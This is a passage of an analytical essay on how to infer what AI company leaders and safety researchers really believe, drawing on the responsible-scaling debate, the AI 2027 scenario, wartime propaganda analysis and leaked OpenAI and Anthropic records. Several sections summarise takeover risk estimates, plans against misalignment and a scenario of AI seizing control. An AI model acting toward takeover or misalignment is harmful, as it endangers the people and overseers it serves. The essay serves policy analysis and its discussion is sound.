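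He may have proposed transparency because stricter laws were politically out of reach, in which case he wanted stricter laws in 2025 and transparency was his second choice. Or he may have thought too little was known about the risks, in which case he would have turned down stricter laws even from a willing Congress and transparency was a first step. Both could be true. He writes that not knowing what form the risks would take made good policies hard to design "even if there had been the will to act". If so, either reason was enough on its own, and he would still have recommended transparency without the other.

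Somebody reading Anthropic's proposals in 2025 couldn't have told from the request for transparency which explanation was right, because Amodei would have made that request either way. A careful reader could have found two clues elsewhere.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (November 2023), he introduced Anthropic's safety policy by describing how hard it is to measure and predict what AI will be able to do. So he didn't invent this argument from uncertainty in 2026 to excuse earlier timidity, though in 2023 he used it to explain a company policy, not a choice of laws.

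The other clue is SB 1047, the California bill of 2024. It went beyond transparency, and it was within reach, since the legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it. If only politics had held Amodei back, he should have welcomed it. He says he had mixed feelings because of his concern about rigid rules. Suppose the probability of mixed feelings was 0.8 if ignorance held him back and 0.3 if only politics did. An analyst who began at 50 percent should then be 73 percent confident that ignorance mattered. But the bill would also have regulated his own company, which might have made him hesitate in either case. If the 0.3 should be 0.6, the estimate falls to 57 percent.

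His stronger requests in 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because both obstacles shrank at about the same time. He writes that the evidence of danger became undeniable within a few months, especially after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could attack computer systems. He also writes that policymakers had become unusually open to acting. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need a period in which the dangers became clearer while Congress lost interest, or the reverse.

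The admission that earlier measures were "not enough" is only moderately strong evidence. It supports critics who accuse Anthropic of asking for less than it thought necessary, but it also helps Amodei argue that lawmakers should now do more.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In the fall of 2023, people working on AI safety argued publicly over whether it is honest to promote a second-best proposal, in this case the responsible scaling policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the standard definition. Under an RSP, a company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or enlarging its models until those protections improve.

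Anthropic had just adopted such a policy. Under it, specified test results would move a model into a stricter category, ASL-3, which required security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic also had to define the next category, ASL-4, before going beyond ASL-3.

METR didn't hide the limits of RSPs. It described them as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves, and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. But someone can believe that without wanting a halt, and readers wanted to know whether the people behind RSPs wanted one.

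Two of the best-known supporters answered in October. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. In his view, a lasting global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs, but it would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He thought good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, and that the current danger was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting trouble.

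Christiano also named a belief that his recommendation depended on, which authors rarely do. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought the opposite.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, went further in *We're not ready* (2023). If it were up to him, the world would pause AI development now. The pause would cover general improvements to AI, the most useful hardware and important new algorithms. It might have to last for decades, perhaps with small advances in between. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if people built very advanced AI soon, in roughly the current way.

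But Karnofsky wasn't campaigning for a pause, partly because he thought it unlikely and partly because he feared that a campaign might produce a bad partial version. For example, researchers might move to countries without the rule, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so that AI would advance faster than ever once the ban ended. He thought a US law against training models beyond the current frontier would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, but that a patchy executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad.

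Someone can want a pause more than anything else and still not ask for it. Suppose a proper global pause is worth 100, widespread RSPs are worth 40, no change is worth 0, and a botched pause is worth −30. A campaign for a pause has a 5 percent chance of producing a proper one, a 35 percent chance of producing a botched one, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 5 − 10.5, or −5.5. A campaign for RSPs that has a 60 percent chance of success has an expected value of 24. If the chance of a botched pause stayed the same, the chance of a proper one would have to exceed about 35 percent for the pause campaign to be the better choice. This person already believes AI is dangerous, so their choice depends on what they expect governments to do.

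Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A global pause would probably have hurt both companies, so his stated preference for a pause deserves some extra weight. But he didn't do anything to bring one about, which limits how much he risked by saying so.

### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 24, 2023), Leahy and Alfour argued that people in the AI safety community who wanted a halt but publicly backed something milder were lying. They said these people kept quiet for fear of sounding extreme and losing influence.

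Leahy and Alfour claimed that many of these people believe all progress toward AGI would already have stopped in a saner world, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. They complained that Amodei had used RSPs to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", and added that anyone who held the belief could easily prove them wrong by writing it down.

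Christiano replied with a link to his post. He said he had never hidden his views and had often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be less risky. Another commenter, Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, reported that a truck had been circling Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the truck, was using the clip to argue against RSPs.

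Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who said he was friendly with many of the people under attack, replied that they probably didn't hold the exact belief Leahy and Alfour ascribed to them. "If it doesn't stop" can mean "if things go on as they are" or "if people do anything short of stopping". He roughly estimated the overall chance of catastrophe at 35 percent, but thought that well-implemented RSPs required by a regulator could bring it below 5 percent. Someone with those estimates is very worried but doesn't think stopping is the only way to get the risk under 10 percent. He also pointed out that many people saw little use in pausing the training of large models while chips and algorithms kept improving. He said that if he ran the United States, he would slow AI down considerably but mostly require something like RSPs.

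The two sides were partly talking about different things. Leahy and Alfour were right that leading supporters of RSPs thought an ideal world would pause, since Christiano and Karnofsky both said so that month. But as Greenblatt pointed out, this didn't commit them to the rest of the belief. Christiano thought good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. He gave 1 percent as an example of the risk that might remain, and said people could reasonably object to calling even that "responsible".

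Under another copy of the post, signed Leahy and Gabe, the commenter who defended campaigning for a $15 minimum wage did so on the condition that the campaigner not misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. An analyst can check whether that condition was met. By the end of October, anyone could look up what Christiano and Karnofsky preferred. This may have been harder before then, because Karnofsky wrote his post after several people told him it would help to be explicit about a pause. He worried that readers might think he opposed one because he wasn't advocating it.

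Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI policy in Washington, wrote in September 2023 that he was not advocating a pause "right now". *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023) said a pause would be useful only if people used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk after it ended. He later co-wrote Plan A, which largely describes such institutions. A reader who noticed only that he hadn't asked for a pause in 2023 could easily have mistaken him for an opponent of slowing AI down.

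### Asking the question directly

The quickest way to learn what someone ideally wants is to ask a question that takes politics out of the answer. In a comment on the post by Leahy and Alfour, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger volunteered that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress toward AGI for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button". But he didn't think a generic government pause would be good policy. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that warming was a real danger, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done the cause substantial harm.

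Either of his answers would be misleading on its own. His answer about the button shows how dangerous he thought AI was, and his view of government shows why he wouldn't campaign for a halt. An analyst who found only the button answer would expect him to support a moratorium bill, and would probably be wrong.

People don't always answer direct questions about AI risk directly. Commenters under the same post argued about a March 2023 Senate hearing where Senator Gary Peters asked witnesses about catastrophic predictions for AI. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, answered that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question. One commenter thought Matheny's answer misrepresented his views. Another watched the video and objected that Peters had finished by asking how fast AI was moving, so Matheny might have been admitting uncertainty about dates. A third noted that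 Peters had used the word "apocalyptic" and that the two witnesses before Matheny had addressed it. The second commenter then mostly agreed that Matheny had chosen not to discuss the risk.

Even so, Matheny's "I don't know" may have been true. The commenters could not show what he believed and were guessing partly from his career. An analyst should record the exact question and what the other witnesses said, and treat the answer as an omission, not a denial.

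Neyman argued more generally that accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence makes discussion almost impossible, because once their words are treated only as tactics, nothing they say can clear them. This procedure has the same problem. If an analyst would have taken Christiano's silence as proof that he secretly wanted a pause, and then took his post as damage control, nothing Christiano said could have changed the analyst's mind.

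### Authors who make their beliefs easier to read

Some authors save the analyst much of this work by saying openly what they want. In its published communications strategy for 2024, MIRI says that its goal is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that policymakers are its main audience. Institutes that want a halt but ask lawmakers for something milder seldom publish a document like that. MIRI's researchers also study strategies they don't favor. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher worked out what would have to go right in each of four possible futures, and made clear that they thought the one they call "Off Switch and Halt" was best.

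MIRI's policy of bluntness is good evidence that it isn't hiding a milder or stricter demand. Not every argument in its papers is a crux, though, as Scher and colleagues' argument from a 10 percent risk shows. Bluntness is easier for a nonprofit with no customers and a long record of alarming statements than for a chief executive or a civil servant, so a less blunt plan from someone else isn't strong evidence that they're hiding something.

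Other authors say what they would want at each level of political support. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that range from needing a great deal of support to needing very little, plus a Plan E for the case where hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company can use a limited share of the company's computing power to reduce risk. Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

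He nevertheless recommends that people work mainly on Plans C and D. If he had published only that advice, readers might have thought he preferred action by companies to action by governments. His estimates show that he prefers government action and is advising people to prepare for the circumstances they are likely to face. The following summer he co-authored AI 2040's Plan A, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Anyone who had read his estimates would have had no reason to suspect a change of mind. The percentages are still guesses that nobody can check, but it is harder for a writer to hide a preference when ranking several plans than when asking for only one.

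### The date in *AI 2027* and the dates its authors expected

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, needs similar care, because readers took its title for a forecast. It describes, month by month, how AI takes over coding and then AI research, and it ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the team saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The scenario reached a large audience, and Axios reports that Vice President Vance read it.

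When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. These estimates are consistent. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 16 percent, 2029 12 percent and 2030 10 percent, and leaves the other 42 percent for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances don't add up to half until 2030.

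A story has to be set in a particular year, so choosing the most likely one was reasonable. That choice also made the scenario more urgent than one set in the median year would have been. Somebody who read only the title would have thought the authors expected AGI sooner than they did.

Journalists later overlooked the same difference. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that the Guardian and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. The newspapers also attributed a forecast based on Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed those settings by default. AI Futures Project conceded that the comparison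 was "tricky", since it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

AI Futures Project now publishes its forecasts separately from its scenarios. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. AI reaches this point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario has AI reaching roughly that point in early 2027, which was more than two years before his median at the start of 2026 and a little over one year before it by April. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's dates then moved slightly earlier again.

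The team has been just as open about Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. He expects that in reality people will not solve these problems in time, so readers can infer almost nothing about his own optimism from the plan's.

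It is harder to say whether Plan A is a second-best proposal. Plan A comes with a shorter sketch of Plan S, which calls for a much longer stop. In the comments under AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better". When a reader proposed strict limits on sharing research, the author was open to a harsher version if the political will appeared, but worried that this would make the risks harder for the public to judge. An analyst should therefore record both feasibility and doubts about the alternatives as part of the reason for choosing Plan A.

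### The main error: treating every omission as concealment

People often leave things out without lying. Leahy and Alfour claim that hiding beliefs in a misleading way is lying. In reply, the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave the example of an iron supplement he takes once a week. If he doesn't mention it in a short conversation, the other person will probably assume he doesn't take one. Nobody would call him a liar, because listeners don't expect to hear every such fact.

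In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour took up the objection that omissions aren't lies. The worst version he had heard was that witnesses in court wouldn't need to swear to tell "the whole truth" if omissions were lies. This is a poor argument about lying, but the oath does mark a useful difference between witnesses, who have promised to leave out nothing important, and people who publish essays, who haven't. A company that files a prospectus has made the same promise as a witness.

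Before suspecting concealment, the analyst should rule out some duller causes.

Some arguments are left out to save space. Mowshowitz predicts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that most people who encounter the plan won't read it and will know it only as a few sentences, such as "we should make a deal with China". Authors who know this cut whatever might crowd out those sentences. For example, Alexander thinks, as he writes in Astral Codex Ten, that a very long delay would eventually become riskier than going ahead, because it would leave humanity exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Plan A's main text leaves out this argument for a limited delay. The argument supports the plan and isn't embarrassing, so tact is an unlikely reason for the omission.

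Authors may say little or nothing about a subject because they lack expertise in it. Christiano wrote that he was no expert on regulation, and he said little in his post about how a law should work. A lawyer writing a plan may likewise say nothing about how to align a model.

Legal limits may explain some omissions. US charities cannot support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so a research institute might describe a policy in detail without naming the bill that contains it. Securities law restricts how a company preparing to sell shares can promote them. Competition law discourages rivals from discussing plans to limit production, so a chief executive who says nothing about a joint slowdown may be following a lawyer's advice.

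An author may leave out a topic because they don't hold the belief the analyst expected to find. Analysts can easily overlook this explanation, because they wrote the list of expected topics and may have filled it with their own convictions. Greenblatt essentially replied to Leahy and Alfour that they had done this.

Concealment becomes a more likely explanation when an author has enough room, knows the subject and faces no legal constraint, but skips a step that the argument needs and skips it again when asked. It becomes less likely if the author discusses the missing subject elsewhere in public. Plan A left galaxies out of its main text but discussed them in a public epilogue, and one reader of *AI 2040 Plan A thread* found even the main plan too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Both facts make it unlikely that the omission was meant to hide stranger beliefs.

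## Check the plan against private records

An analyst who has only published texts often can't tell tact from concealment. But sometimes a lawsuit or a leak makes private emails, diaries or internal messages public, and the analyst can compare them with what the author said publicly at the time. Historians have long done this with governments, and their results give a rough idea of how much a persuasive text can reveal before the private records become public.

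### How well wartime analysts read German propaganda

During the Second World War, a US government unit monitored German radio to infer what Germany's leaders expected and intended. One of its analysts, Alexander George, later compared the unit's inferences with captured German documents, especially the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, and published the results in his book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). He concluded that 81 percent of the inferences were accurate, according to *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo from the unit's successor, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service.

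The analysts started with a broadcast's content and asked what the propagandists were trying to achieve. Then they asked what the leaders must have been planning, expecting or facing to want that result. They could do this without knowing whether the broadcast was true. Harold Graves, who organized the unit, explained the method to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. If the boy is asked who won and says his opponent didn't fight fair, the boy probably lost. Similarly, when German radio broadcast atrocity stories, the war might have been going badly for Germany.

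This only works if the analyst knows how the speaker normally talks. In FBIS's example, China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American planes in 1971. Nothing had followed the first 495, so analysts could safely ignore it. But in December 1978 China used threats against Vietnam that it hadn't used since it invaded India in 1962, and two months later it invaded. An AI executive's tenth speech about catastrophe may mean as little as the 496th warning, but a phrase the executive has never used before deserves a closer look.

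George described some of the wartime cases in an earlier article, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956). One question in 1943 was whether Germany would launch another huge summer offensive in Russia. In late May, officials in Washington expected an attack on a "monstrous" scale. The propaganda analysts inferred that no such attack was coming, and the records support their inference. In his order of March 13, Hitler spoke only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels wrote in his diary on May 7 that a limited offensive toward Kursk would start soon.

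The analysts also made mistakes. The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, describes two cases where the British did better. In one, British analysts used German promises of revenge to estimate when Germany would have its new V-weapons ready, assuming Goebbels wouldn't risk disappointing his own public by making them more than about three months too early. In the other, the Americans missed German worries about North Africa, where the Allies landed in 1942, because they were looking for signs of what Germany expected in northern Europe and nobody had told them to look for those worries. An analyst who reads a plan only for signs that its author fears China can miss the author's other worries in the same way.

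The 81 percent figure warrants caution because George could score only the inferences that surviving records confirmed or contradicted, and he was assessing his own unit's work. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a well-informed person who never listened to German radio would have been right 70 percent of the time, the broadcasts improved accuracy by only 11 percentage points.

Later experience was mixed. Terrazas (2021) recounts in *Propanal* that in November 1950, propaganda analysts estimated that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, while other intelligence organizations reported 18,000 "volunteers". The propaganda analysts relied only on how unusual China's propaganda had become, and their estimate was much closer to the truth. But another CIA office thought that analysts should describe only the nature and direction of propaganda, and called any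 further conclusions "dangerous".

Inferences from transition plans are unlikely to reach 81 percent accuracy. The wartime analysts could study the output of a whole country's media, coordinated by Goebbels, every day for years, whereas the head of an AI company may publish three essays. The analysts were also mostly asking what a government planned or expected, which is more like asking whether a company will slow down than whether its chief executive really fears extinction.

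### Leaders in public and behind closed doors

A few political scientists have used secret recordings to compare leaders' public and private words more directly. They usually have software count certain kinds of words. For example, it sorts verbs by whether they describe hostile or cooperative acts, and by whether the speaker's side or someone else performs them. The totals give a rough score for how hostile the speaker thinks the world is and how the speaker prefers to deal with it.

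In 2000, Gregory Marfleet used this method on John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, comparing his public statements with newly available records of his private discussions. Kennedy's scores differed between the two and changed during the crisis, and he was more belligerent in private at the start. Jonathan Renshon studied Kennedy again in 2009 and found that Kennedy's public statements were a reasonable guide to his private beliefs. The two findings are compatible, because someone's general outlook can be the same in public and in private even if he hides what he thinks in a particular week.

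Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh's 2014 study of Saddam Hussein gives the most detail. Saddam recorded thousands of his own meetings and phone calls and didn't expect outsiders to hear them. Dyson and Raleigh compared 58,000 words of this private talk with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They scored him on four measures: how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own approach was, how much control he thought he had over events, and how complex his thinking was. They did this overall and separately for the United States, Iran and Israel, which made 16 comparisons.

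Saddam's public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about eight, though the comparisons aren't independent, because the overall scores include the material on the three countries. The scores differed mainly in complexity. He used words like "possibly" and "approximately" more in private, and words like "certainly" and "absolutely" more in public.

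If AI executives are similar, an analyst can trust the direction of a public view more than its confidence. Someone who writes that AI will certainly transform the economy by 2030 probably expects big changes, but might tell a colleague that they could easily take until 2035. The studies can't show whether specific claims are sincere, because a hostility score doesn't measure whether Saddam believed a particular statement about Iran. Dyson and Raleigh point out that he may also have been performing for his ministers.

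### The OpenAI founders' emails and diary

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. He claimed that the other founders had broken a promise to run it as a nonprofit for everyone's benefit. Both sides released old emails to support their case. Parts of a diary by another founder, Greg Brockman, became public in January 2026, before the trial.

For each private record, the analyst notes who wrote it, what they wanted from the reader and who released it, then looks for the closest public statement on the same subject. The table does this for five of the OpenAI records.

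| Subject | In private | In public | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger of AI | May 2015: Altman tells Musk that AI almost certainly can't be stopped, so somebody other than Google should build it first | February and March 2015: Altman writes that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity and that governments should regulate it | Sincerity about the danger, with an important reason missing |
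| Openness | January 2016: Sutskever tells the founders that OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building advanced AI | December 2015: OpenAI says it will strongly encourage researchers to publish and will share any patents | Tailoring |
| Google's lead | February 2016: Musk writes that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, is causing him "extreme mental stress" | June 2016: Musk tells a conference that only one AI company worries him, and won't name it | Sincerity, with a name left out |
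| Nonprofit status | November 2017: Brockman writes in his diary that he doesn't want to say they are committed to it | April 2018: OpenAI's charter promises to serve humanity and says this will take substantial resources | Both |
| Musk's departure | Fall 2017 and early 2018: the founders argue over who will control OpenAI, and Musk wants to attach it to Tesla, his car company | February 2018: OpenAI says his leaving will prevent a future conflict with Tesla's AI work | Tailoring |

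Altman's email to Musk is the most useful of these for finding a crux. A reader of his blog in early 2015 could have expected him to stay away from building superhuman AI. Three months later, he was proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI". The belief that somebody would build it anyway connects his blog and his proposal. If Altman had thought governments could stop everyone, his fear of AI would have been a reason to support a ban rather than start a lab.

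Altman also promised in the email to "aggressively support all regulation", which matches his blog. But he was writing to Musk, a potential funder who had already publicly compared AI to summoning a demon. Musk would have liked the promise whether or not Altman meant it, so it is only slightly better evidence of Altman's beliefs than the blog post.

The emails about openness show clear tailoring. Sutskever was replying to an article in which Scott Alexander argued that publishing everything could help a reckless group build dangerous AI. Sutskever accepted the concern and wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

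Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had told the public about its openness without mentioning that it might be temporary or that it helped to attract staff. The announcement wasn't necessarily false, since the company did publish a lot of research in its first years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. The founders had told each other roughly the same thing more than two years earlier. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the promise of openness would have wanted to know sooner.

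Brockman's diary is harder to interpret. In September 2017, the founders were arguing over who would control a possible for-profit company. Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In November, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

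The entry is good evidence that Brockman thought OpenAI might soon stop being purely a nonprofit, and that he evidently cared about the difference between leaving something unsaid and lying. Whether it shows dishonesty toward Musk depends on what the founders told him that fall, which the two sides dispute. OpenAI points out that Musk himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, as long as he controlled it. The charter's public statement about needing substantial resources was true, but nobody could have guessed from it that the founders had spent months discussing a for-profit. OpenAI announced one in March 2019.

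### Anthropic's 2023 presentation to investors

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a confidential presentation that Anthropic was using to raise money. The company planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the time. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

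A month earlier, Anthropic had argued in an essay on its approach to safety that it had to work with large models because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in them. It also wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology. The company had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and held it back for research. It began to release Claude only once the gap with other companies' models had narrowed.

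Anthropic told both audiences that AI might soon change the world. But investors in an AI company want to hear this, so the presentation adds little evidence beyond the essay. The claim about an unbeatable lead appears only in the presentation, and it makes Anthropic sound much keener to race than the essay does. Anthropic could still have meant what it wrote in both. If it believed that the leaders of 2025 would stay ahead forever and that its rivals were careless, it would have had a safety reason to want the lead as well as a commercial one. An analyst should mark the pair as tailoring. The presentation was confidential, but it was also a sales document, so an analyst should not assume that it shows what Anthropic really thought.

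A leaked message is more revealing, because Amodei was explaining a decision its readers would dislike. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the message, sent in July 2025, he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that people would call this hypocritical. He also worried that the prospect of more money later would give such investors "soft power" over the company. He proposed taking as much as possible without accepting conditions, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for any.

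The message shows that Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments didn't stop him from seeking their money. It also supports the view that the concern is sincere, since he repeated it when it made his own decision look worse. But he was writing to Anthropic's employees, many of whom shared the concern, and ignoring it would probably have upset them more.

### What early backers and staff say they were told

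In 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long collection of evidence that Anthropic's leaders had misled people. It combines several kinds of evidence, which an analyst should separate before drawing conclusions.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from the collection | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anthropic's 2023 safety essay; Amodei's message about Gulf investors; severance agreements that barred former staff from criticizing the company or revealing that they couldn't | What the company wrote or signed, though not always why |
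| Recollections | Two early investors and a writer say they understood that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities | What listeners took away |
| Disputed or unconfirmed claims | That the leaders made a firm promise about the frontier; that a co-founder lied about the severance agreements; that Anthropic backed a limit on chip exports to keep Saudi money from OpenAI | Very little until somebody produces a document or another witness |

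Samin himself marks the claim about Saudi money as speculative, because he couldn't confirm it with several independent sources.

The dispute about the frontier matters most for Anthropic's plans. The investor Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, so that it wouldn't fuel a race.

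In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a time but "never an explicit commitment".

Three similar accounts are better evidence than one, but these aren't fully independent. Gwern wrote his down after Moskovitz's had become public, and Samin relayed Singh's. All three people are also remembering a conversation about future plans, where "we intend to" can easily be misremembered as "we promised to". Together the accounts make it likely that Amodei said something reassuring about the frontier, but they can't establish his exact words.

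The presentation to investors fits Gwern's memory that Anthropic meant to *train* the strongest models. It fits less well with holding back their release, since investors who put billions into the best model would expect the company to sell it. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between Gwern's conversation and the presentation, and greatly increased competition, so Amodei may have changed his mind. If so, the early backers can reasonably complain that nobody told them.

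One person Samin quotes lists six explanations, from listeners reading too much into a remark to a deliberate lie. He argues that the difference between several of them hardly matters in practice. If smart people with influence over Amodei keep leaving conversations with him reassured and mistaken, others should be more skeptical of feeling reassured, whatever Amodei's motives. This is good advice for an investor deciding whom to trust. An analyst looking for cruxes still needs to tell the explanations apart, because a person who changed his mind about racing will respond to new evidence differently from one who never meant to hold back.

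Samin asks Anthropic's employees how likely they would be to see the conduct he describes if their leaders cared mostly about winning, and how likely if those leaders were trustworthy. He is right to ask for this likelihood ratio. But he chose his examples to support one side, so a fair answer would also have to count the promises that Anthropic kept.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

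On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

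Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also said current models pose low risk.

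That caveat is easy to drop from a summary, but without it Hubinger could be taken to mean that Anthropic is selling a product that might kill everyone. His fear is about later, much stronger systems, which explains how he can help a company release today's models and still expect a serious chance of disaster within ten years.

His reply is strong evidence of his beliefs. Suppose four in ten alignment leaders who put the risk above 10 percent would say so in public while their employer was preparing to sell shares, but only one in a hundred of the others would make the same claim. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so an analyst who was 50 percent sure that he means it should end up about 98 percent sure.

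The reply is much weaker evidence of what Amodei believes. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so its head of alignment science might well have this fear even if its chief executive didn't. If the chance of such a reply is 0.4 when Amodei shares the fear and 0.25 when he doesn't, an analyst who starts at 50 percent should move only to 62 percent. Hubinger's "we" is his impression of his colleagues, and he couldn't speak for all of them.

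His job makes him a much better witness on the missing plan. If Anthropic had a convincing method for aligning superintelligence, he would almost certainly know, so an analyst can be fairly confident that Anthropic's public proposals in the fall of 2026 didn't depend on already having one. This fits Amodei's essays, where he asks for more time to do safety work.

Stanciuc calls the exchange evidence of "a trap", because both men think the danger is real and neither thinks a company can solve the problem by stopping on its own. The exchange also helps with the crux map. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they seem to agree about the danger, so their crux is probably not the size of the risk. They may disagree about how much good a worried person can do inside a leading company, or about whether anyone should take part in something so dangerous even if others will do it anyway.

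Two employees can't show what most of their colleagues think. People who resign in protest, and people who answer them in public, feel more strongly than most. An anonymous survey of staff would be better evidence, especially if it had separate questions about the danger, the company's plan and whether the company should stop.

### Private readers and selected leaks

Nearly every private record discussed here had a reader whom its author wanted to persuade, so it may not show what the author really believed. Altman wanted Musk's money, Anthropic wanted investors' money, and Amodei wanted his staff to accept a decision they disliked. Farrell and Gibbons showed that a speaker may be more or less honest in public than in private, depending on what each audience rewards.

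Brockman's diary had no such reader, which makes it unusually valuable. But people use diaries to think, and they may reject a thought the day after writing it down. Reporters often quoted a line in which Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The line shows that he thought about money, but not that money mattered more to him than the mission, or that he would have acted differently without it.

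Lawsuits also produce a biased selection of records, because each side searches a huge number of them for the few that hurt the other. Suppose a sincere founder writes something cynical in 2 percent of diary entries, and a cynical founder does so in 20 percent. Over 200 entries, the sincere founder has a 98 percent chance of writing at least one cynical line, and the cynical founder is practically certain to. A hostile lawyer would find one in either diary, so a single damaging quotation is almost no evidence of cynicism (its likelihood ratio is about 1.02). The total number of such entries would be far more informative, since the sincere founder would write about 4 on average and the cynical one about 40. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context, and anyone who wants to check has to read the surrounding entries.

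The subject of a lawsuit also determines which records become public. Musk's case was about money, control and nonprofit status, so the lawyers had little reason to publish emails about how to align superintelligence. It would be a mistake to conclude from the court files that the founders rarely thought about safety, because the files reflect the lawyers' interests. Leaks have a similar bias, because satisfied employees seldom send documents to reporters.

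The best records are therefore complete ones, or at least ones that both sides have had a chance to add to. But private records may become less candid, because anyone now running an AI company knows that a court could publish their messages in a few years, and a careful executive will write with that in mind.

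## Check the plan against what its author does and gives up

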